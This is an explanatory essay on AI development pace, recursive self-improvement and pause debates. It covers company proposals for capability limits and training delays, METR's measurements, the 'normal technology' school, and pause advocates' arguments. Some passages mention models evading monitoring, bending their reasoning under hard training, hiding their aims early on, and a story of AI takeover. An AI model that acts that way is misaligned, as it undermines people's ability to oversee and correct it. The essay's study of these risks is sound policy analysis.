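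Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although they could help competitors judge its progress. Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing them despite this risk in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic says that outsiders often overestimate the computing power behind its models, which is another reason to want a different measure.

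A week later, Altman and Brockman included the idea in a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

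They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This argument for a limit does not depend on feedback, because a slow and steady trend would eventually produce such a system too. A law that only slowed progress would therefore postpone the problem they describe.

The proposed limit would move only when a developer proves its safeguards, so it could still stop a developer who has no proof. Downes (2026) therefore goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the limit would do little if each company judged its own proof. The proposal resembles the licensing system that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023, except that the companies, rather than an agency, would agree on the thresholds.

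Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published loss figures for Anthropic's own models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for doing tasks well. Second, developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train and test a model. Third, a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

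Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how large the first problem is. A lower loss means a model predicts text better, and a higher index score means it does better on tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss is the most predictable quantity in AI, but how closely a measure tracks the danger matters more for a safety limit.

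Pachocki had described a danger of the route Kaplan worried about. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that training a model hard enough on very difficult tasks can teach it to bend its reasoning to reach a goal, even if its intentions are generally good. A limit that encouraged more of this training could make the behaviour more common.

Pachocki and Kaplan agreed on more than their dispute suggests, since Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wanted companies to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than loss does but are harder to measure. METR has the same difficulty. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state that these capabilities "are getting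 harder to measure".

### Whether feedback justifies pacing

Self-improving AI is a reason to slow development only if people can understand the warning signs in time and use the delay well. The length of the delay also matters.

The earlier faster-than-exponential curve, with doublings that take 12 months, then 6, then 3, illustrates the possible effect of a waiting period. Suppose a company trains a new model at each doubling and all capability research stops during the wait.

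| Increase in capability | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 21.0 months | 21.9 months | 24.9 months | 26.9 months |
| 32 times | 23.3 months | 25.1 months | 31.1 months | 35.1 months |
| 1,024 times | 24.0 months | 28.1 months | 41.7 months | 50.6 months |

Any fixed wait prevents the blow-up, because no doubling can take less time than the wait. This supports Amodei's claim that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor. But a 14-day wait delays a 32-fold increase by less than two months, whereas a 90-day wait delays it by about a year. The table also overstates these delays, because Anthropic's rule allows researchers to keep working with the previous model during the wait.

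The record on warning signs is mixed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In the private one, its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2 times, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

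The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If a company has to act only when it is sure it has crossed a threshold, this much uncertainty can delay action for a long time. A more cautious rule would require the company to act once it can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold.

METR published its review nearly four months after 15 July. At twice the old speed, that is enough time for about eight months' worth of progress. Anthropic also kept building models in that time. The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model was far ahead of anything Anthropic had released.

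Insiders saw the signs earlier, and Amodei and Pachocki wrote publicly in September, but the warning reached outsiders late and with much of the evidence missing. Evaluators inside the companies would shorten that delay, but they would not solve the problem Pachocki described. Unlike a rocket's pressure tank, which gets louder as it approaches failure, a model's written reasoning becomes less informative as the model becomes more capable.

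Anthropic used some of its extra time on safety, and Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Better security makes it harder for someone to steal a model, or for a model to misuse the company's computers, but it is not evidence that the next model will have better aims. Expecting better aims requires assuming that lessons from current models will carry over to their successors. OpenAI made the same assumption when it argued in March 2025 that releasing models aids safety.

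Pachocki gave a reason to doubt that a very long delay would keep producing results. Much of the concrete progress in alignment so far has come alongside advances in capabilities, and OpenAI could read its models' reasoning only after it had built models that reason. If that pattern continues, researchers will learn most early in a delay, while existing models still show unexplained behaviour to study. This favours repeated, limited delays with a review after each one, provided the reviewers can extend them.

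### The charges of self-interest

Critics argued that the companies' remedies were too weak for the danger they described. The clearest example is that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait but recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. An innocent explanation is that a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, while a law would hold them all back equally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This explains why Anthropic chose 14 days, but it doesn't show that 14 days is enough.

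Anthropic also takes part in the race it warns about. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. He replies that racing encourages others to race too, and is not worth it if even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful choices can make the risks very small.

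Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. A reputation for safety may attract investors and customers. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay, and rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it came out. But one morning's trading is a poor guide to anyone's motives, and Anthropic had already published its evidence on self-improvement in June and its call for pacing in September. The listing gives more reason to watch whether the company keeps its promises once shareholders want faster releases than to doubt why it made them.

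A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The Chinese commentary argues that for a country trying to catch up, slowing down means never catching up, and that mandatory standards and outside audits would write the leaders' advantage into law. Amodei's own position partly supports this criticism. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. But his proposed law would let companies well behind the frontier catch up.

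The rest of his legislative plan would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Officials or licensed testers could block its training runs, states could pass stricter laws, and compliance would not protect it from lawsuits. A company mainly interested in avoiding regulation would be unlikely to ask for any of these. Anthropic has also already given up weeks of training time and the work of senior capability researchers, just as OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

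The order of events is also evidence that the companies are sincere. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident happened in July, and other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious ones. Amodei and Pachocki changed their requests after these events and named the evidence that had changed their minds. Critics have a stronger case against the remedies than against the companies' motives, because a sincere company can still choose a delay that is too short.

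## The case for treating AI as normal technology

Amodei and Pachocki wanted to slow AI development because of how quickly self-improving systems might advance. The "normal technology" school thinks the speed of development matters much less than how people use AI. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the school's founding essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform the economy, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome and do not give it a probability.

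### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an advance in AI affects society only after passing through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with examples from programming.

| Stage | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Finding new ideas and the computing power to test them |
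| Products | An AI code editor | Making the system reliable in real use |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Learning new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Reorganising companies and changing laws |

"AI as Normal Technology" relies least on claims about the pace of invention, because it argues that product development and adoption would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. It also suggests that researchers may slow invention by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades.

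AI products take time to develop because a system often has to learn from real mistakes, which can do damage. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Makers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but they needed more than two decades because they could not let cars learn by crashing.

Electricity shows how long adoption and adaptation can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

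Fields such as medicine have a further reason for caution. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Programming has since provided a better test than those early surveys. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams, which a year earlier had been only a hope or a fear. They still needed programmers. They released software moderately faster, but it was unclear how much users had gained. This supports the claim that a new capability does not transform an industry by itself. It also shows that adoption can be fast, since many programmers changed how they worked in about a year.

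### Resilience and nonproliferation

If harm comes mainly from how people use AI, most defences should target those uses. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

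They extend this reasoning to a general policy of resilience and want governments to prepare before any harm occurs. They admit that if they are wrong about superintelligence, some resilience policies would backfire.

| Policy | If AI remains a normal technology | If developers build a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning systems, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
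| More technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Helps | May make the system harder to control |
| Licences for powerful models, bans on open ones | Concentrates the market and weakens defences | May help to contain the system |

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends the policies in the first two rows of the table however AI develops. It also recommends pursuing open models and competition, but cautiously and with readiness to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models because nobody can withdraw them after release, as with GPT-2.

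The last row is an example of nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people or countries have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would require ever more intrusive surveillance. They also think nonproliferation would make society brittle. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw would affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a powerful model leaked, defenders would have had no practice against weaker ones.

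These are good reasons not to rely on nonproliferation alone. But a restriction that eventually fails can still give defenders a year or two to prepare, and the essay does not weigh that benefit against the drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They would fund research into how criminals actually use AI, which they say is strikingly scarce, and judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. They do not oppose regulation, which they note can speed up adoption. For example, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly after American aviation officials set clear rules for small drones in 2016.

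### Slow change with surprising effects

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide to the essay that "normal" does not mean "mundane or predictable", although the word suggests that AI's future is easy to foresee. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor consider technical capabilities easier to predict than social effects, which they called "anyone's guess" for the next three to five years. They recommend resilience because institutions will have to react to effects that nobody foresaw.

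The school therefore treats the speed of change as predictable and its consequences as hard to predict. These views are compatible, just as a government can know that a railway will take ten years to build without knowing which towns along it will prosper.

The case for resilience depends on AI's harms being both unforeseeable and slow to grow. If people can't foresee harms, they have to notice and repair them as they appear, which works only if the harms grow slowly compared with the time a repair takes. If a new harm affects 1,000 people when someone notices it, it will affect 2,000 if it doubles once before the repair is ready, and about a million if it doubles ten times.

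| Harm doubles every | People affected if repair takes 6 months | If repair takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 months | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Month | 64,000 | 4.1 million |

Preparation can shorten repair time, which the table shows matters most for fast harms. But this kind of preparation doesn't help with harms that nobody can repair. So the case for resilience depends on assumptions about how fast harms happen and whether they can be reversed.

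The school's speed limits support the first premise only for some harms. A hospital has to change its procedures before an AI system can make decisions about patients, but a chatbot can feed someone's delusions without any institution changing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies now deliver new capabilities to users instantly, but they reply that delivery is not adoption, and that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. This is a good answer about productivity but a weaker one about harms, because a few users can do or suffer a lot of damage.

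The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the essay's claim that risks come from deployment, because the attack happened during a test, before any product had reached the public. Better computer security, which the school recommends, would have helped. But the harm came from development, so none of the limits on adoption applied.

### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

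The likelihood of an irreparable disaster matters when deciding whether to rely on resilience. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate that likelihood reliably enough for governments to use.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgment. Car insurers can estimate risks by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. People's judgments also differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38%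 among people with a strong forecasting record. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters.

Track records do not settle who is right, because scores barely register exaggeration of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below ε, which they set at 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet the two differ on only a fraction ε of questions, and by an average score of about ε on those, so the overall gap is about ε². To detect so small a gap above the luck in the scores takes about

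1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

from each of them. This assumes that they answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone is likely to answer.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a figure such as 3% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence and recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty.

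It also weakens the school's confidence that there will be no fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise to superintelligence. That confidence has no track record either. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the industrial revolution as a basis for estimating extinction risk, but in 2025 they relied on it and on electricity to argue that change would be gradual. They could reply that they use history only to predict the typical outcome, and that several past technologies did spread slowly. This supports their forecast about adoption, but not their rejection of a fast takeoff, which would be unlike anything in those histories.

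A reader made a similar objection in a comment below the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk, though they call that risk too uncertain to estimate. They had also asked for policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted the same policies to do good if the risk is high. Audits and incident reporting do good in both cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that wide access to open models may not if the risk is high.

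*AI as Normal Technology* also argues on moral grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to prove their case. This is a reason to favour inaction under uncertainty. But people who never agreed to a risk of catastrophe could reasonably reject being exposed to it, so the principle does not clearly favour developers.

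### Self-improvement as an exception

In 2025 the school treated recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. They also thought it would not produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world data. In a footnote they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved RSI. They also said that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale".

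The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers recursive self-improvement the central disagreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he writes that he and his colleagues expect a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, which would produce systems so capable that the limits described by the normal-technology school no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was mostly talking past them. Both sides could agree that AI will soon do AI research and still disagree about how much a better AI system could achieve without slow experiments on people, institutions and the physical world.

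During 2026 Narayanan gave more prominence to the framework's exception for discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement (RSI). In July he told the International Conference on Machine Learning that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurred. In the published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he also wrote that people should take RSI seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

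The condition could become relevant soon. In Import AI in May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. If he is right, a framework meant for the next few decades could reach its stated limit in about two years.

In September, Narayanan warned against reading a chart from Anthropic, which showed how much of its work AI had automated, as a sign of an imminent intelligence explosion. He argued that a company can hand tasks to AI without automating its whole research process, and that even full automation might not speed up progress. Researchers who use similar models may also end up with similar ideas. He expected people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify precisely. He thought this bottleneck was good because it gave people many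 points at which to supervise AI.

"Full RSI" could remove those points. Narayanan therefore called a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". A compute threshold is a legal limit on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing.

This is a change of emphasis, because in 2025 the school mostly wanted regulators to focus on how AI is used and leave development alone, apart from transparency rules. A rule against closed-loop RSI would govern what a company does in its own lab, possibly before any harm occurs. Such a rule fits the rest of the framework because Narayanan's case for relaxed rules depends on people remaining in control.

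Deciding when a loop has closed is difficult. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view. A regulator would need inspectors and a definition they could check, such as that no person approves the choice of experiments or the start of a training run. A compute threshold may track the danger poorly, but officials can at least specify it as a number.

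### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that even fully autonomous AI research would probably not lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reason is that ideas get harder to find, so each gain takes exponentially more resources. Research may therefore need better AI just to keep up its current pace.

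A simple model shows what such an estimate implies. Suppose each unit of progress helps researchers make r further units, which lead to another r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1/(1 − r)

If each round of progress produces r times as much progress in the next, the process never dies out when r is 1 or more. A loop that would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the original progress. At an r of 0.5, feedback doubles total progress, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. A weak loop is therefore reassuring only while it stays weak, because the total rises more and more steeply as r approaches 1.

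Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He conceded that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence of a stronger effect than Naam described, but not of runaway acceleration.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports part of his case with mathematics. It shows that growth to infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. This requires the time for one trip around the loop, from one AI generation to the next, to shrink rapidly towards zero, and training runs and experiments take time. But some growth is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. One example is

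dx/dt = kx ln x

where x starts above 1. A process like this could still outrun any institution. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's piece and calls himself agnostic, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman even without an explosion.

### Whether there will be a warning

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on timing in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She pointed out that slow adoption reflects how long the most cautious users take, whereas the danger may come from the first harmful use. Criminals can start using AI before hospitals have rewritten their procedures. She also worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the public would see little until very capable systems arrived.

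Narayanan gave three reasons to expect enough warning. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that good measurement could help make it so. He also said that abandoning the assumption of continuity would leave policy in "a very bad place", because the argument for action would resemble a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. This last reason concerns what makes a public argument convincing, and it does not make sudden change less likely, just as Sornette's moral objection did not make black swans less likely.

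Narayanan named evidence that would change his mind. He said it would be a "big shift" if a general-purpose assistant could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. He would also change many of his views if AI companies were letting AI run teams and handle large sums of money internally. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic gave it close to the kind of access Cotra had in mind. METR found that AI was speeding up research, which fits her concern, but its published findings do not show Anthropic giving AI that kind of authority.

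Earlier in the conversation, Cotra had asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could help random high-school students make smallpox. He said he would rather screen the necessary materials than pause AI, but he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. Cotra replied that by the time of such a trial, people might wish they had restricted open models two years earlier.

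### Policies both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* writers published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The essay grew partly out of a two-day workshop where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* writers that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, the world would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* writers thought it would probably arrive by then, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers could not build such a system entirely in a laboratory, because it would need a long feedback loop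 with the real world.

One expectation that the rival camps shared has already failed. They all thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI solved open problems in mathematics in 2026. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI under the normal-technology school's theory, because mistakes do little harm and a computer can often check a proof. Even so, the camps' agreement did not make the forecast reliable.

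The two groups agree on several policies regardless of that forecast. Both want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they oppose letting current AI systems control critical infrastructure on their own. They also regard alignment as unsolved and therefore think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

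Although their school had said little about self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint essay that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. They still expected outside bottlenecks to prevent an explosion. But they supported transparency about AI research inside companies because it would reveal which side was right, and because secrecy would make any rapid advance harder to oversee. The essay leaves open what a government should do if it finds such an explosion under way.

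## Pause advocates on a foreseeable end and an unforeseeable path

Pause advocates want governments to act before anyone detects an intelligence explosion. Many argue that superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but that nobody can foresee when it will arrive or how the disaster would unfold. Their case depends on both claims, because expecting a disaster gives people more reason to stop, and not knowing the date means they can't plan to keep building until shortly before it.

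### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people signed it, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

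The letter used the surprise framing. The signatories wrote that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems. They asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not predict extinction. They connected this uncertainty to a pause through a premise about the burden of proof: developers should build powerful systems only once people have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of setting up the reverse rule, under which anyone who wants caution has to prove the danger.

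The signatories wanted experts to use the six-month pause to write safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the systems were as unpredictable as the signatories said, six months would probably not have been enough.

The Future of Life Institute dropped the time limit in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction mentions "potential human extinction" alongside unemployment and loss of freedom, so people could sign without believing that extinction was likely. The public support requirement does not depend on predictability, because people may reject a technology even if experts know exactly what it will do.

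### The missing fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* why he did not expect a moment when everyone would agree that the danger was close. He started from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%.

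Yudkowsky thinks people are less afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that people could act on without embarrassment. Whenever a system did something impressive, experts could argue that the task was easier than it had looked, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

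Yudkowsky also argued that even the people making a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people can rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead, but can sometimes say useful things about its consequences.

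A reader's comment below the essay gives a mathematical illustration. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. Yet the chance of seeing a 1 within 100 rolls is

1 − (19/20)^100 = 99.4%

So an event can be almost certain while its timing stays as uncertain as ever. Unlike rolls of a die, AI research builds on earlier progress, and by 2026 METR could measure some of the acceleration. The comparison also covers only whether superintelligence will arrive, not what it would do.

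In 2017 Yudkowsky used this argument to call for alignment research to start immediately, not for a ban. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted him telling readers, "You can either act despite that, or not act." Supporting a ban required the further belief that the research would not succeed in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. He was uncertain about timing in both positions, so that uncertainty cannot explain why he moved from one to the other.

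Events since then have partly borne out the essay. Experts still dispute the evidence, and Narayanan and Naam accept that AI is helping to build AI but don't expect a runaway. But people have come closer to a public alarm than Yudkowsky expected. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in September a junior Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X and prompted many members of Congress to call for new rules. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its 2025 statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does.

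### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the strongest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international agreement to stop research toward superintelligence. They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls", and say a good forecaster looks for the easy ones.

In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes the main examples Yudkowsky and Soares use. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody can say which numbers will be drawn. Anyone can also predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and a hard call how it would do so.

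The combination is coherent. The chance of an outcome is an average over all the routes by which events could unfold:

P(outcome) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route) × P(outcome given that route)

A forecaster can predict an outcome without knowing which route events will take, but must know that nearly every route leads there. Suppose extinction follows 99% of the time on the routes Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and 20% of the time on other routes. The overall risk is 98% if the other routes have a 1% chance of occurring, and 60% if they have a 50% chance.

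The rules of the draw determine how many lottery outcomes lose, and physics and long experience show that the ice cube will melt. The main objection to the book is that no comparable theory exists for superintelligence, so being confident about the end requires the same kind of knowledge that the authors say is unavailable for the path.

Another of their easy calls is that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves. This is a good reply on the question of power, but it doesn't settle what a superintelligence would want, because we already know that Stockfish aims to win. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares reason as they do about the lottery. They think an advanced AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and that so few of the possible preferences are good for people that the AI is extremely unlikely to end up with one of those.

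Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, objects that the results of training are not a matter of chance. It argues that evolution works only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. The company considers training more like upbringing, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., reproduces the company's argument with critical comments.

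Upbringing is a better comparison for how precisely training can shape a system, but children are also born with human instincts, which AI systems lack. The dispute is therefore about how strongly training narrows the range of possible preferences. That is an empirical question, but the lottery comparison assumes an answer.

Mechanize also doubts that developers would have only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, and that the methods then have to work the first time. Mechanize answers that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, which would let developers correct mistakes along the way. Microsoft, for example, has more power than an individual but cannot take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would make little difference how slowly the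 dragons grew up. Their reply holds if an AI hides its aims early on or its aims change as it becomes more powerful, but not if its early behaviour is a good guide to its later behaviour. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment also depends on whether early behaviour is a good guide.

Other critics want to see the path itself. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* accepts that a catastrophe is possible but says nobody has shown him how it would happen, and puts the burden of proof on those who want governments to intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares spend a third of their book on a story of an AI takeover, but Quirk worries that readers who find fault with its details will think they have refuted the whole argument. A story with many uncertain steps will probably not happen exactly as told, even if its ending is likely to come about in some other way.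 For the same reason, a vivid story adds little support to the claim that the ending is nearly certain.

As a fallback, the authors argue more modestly that even a reader who cannot judge their case should see that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk finds this persuasive. He agrees that superintelligence could defeat humanity but doubts that it certainly would, and he thinks people should not build it whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. People can therefore call for a stop without sharing the certainty in the book's title, provided the stakes are high enough.

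### Driving in fog

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues for stopping with the image of a car in fog. He used it in an April 2026 talk, which he posted as *The fog is thick*. After Amodei's September essay on pacing, Häggström asked readers to imagine driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that they can hardly see a hand in front of them. He wrote that Amodei's proposal was like slowing to 50 km/h, when "You need to stop the car!"

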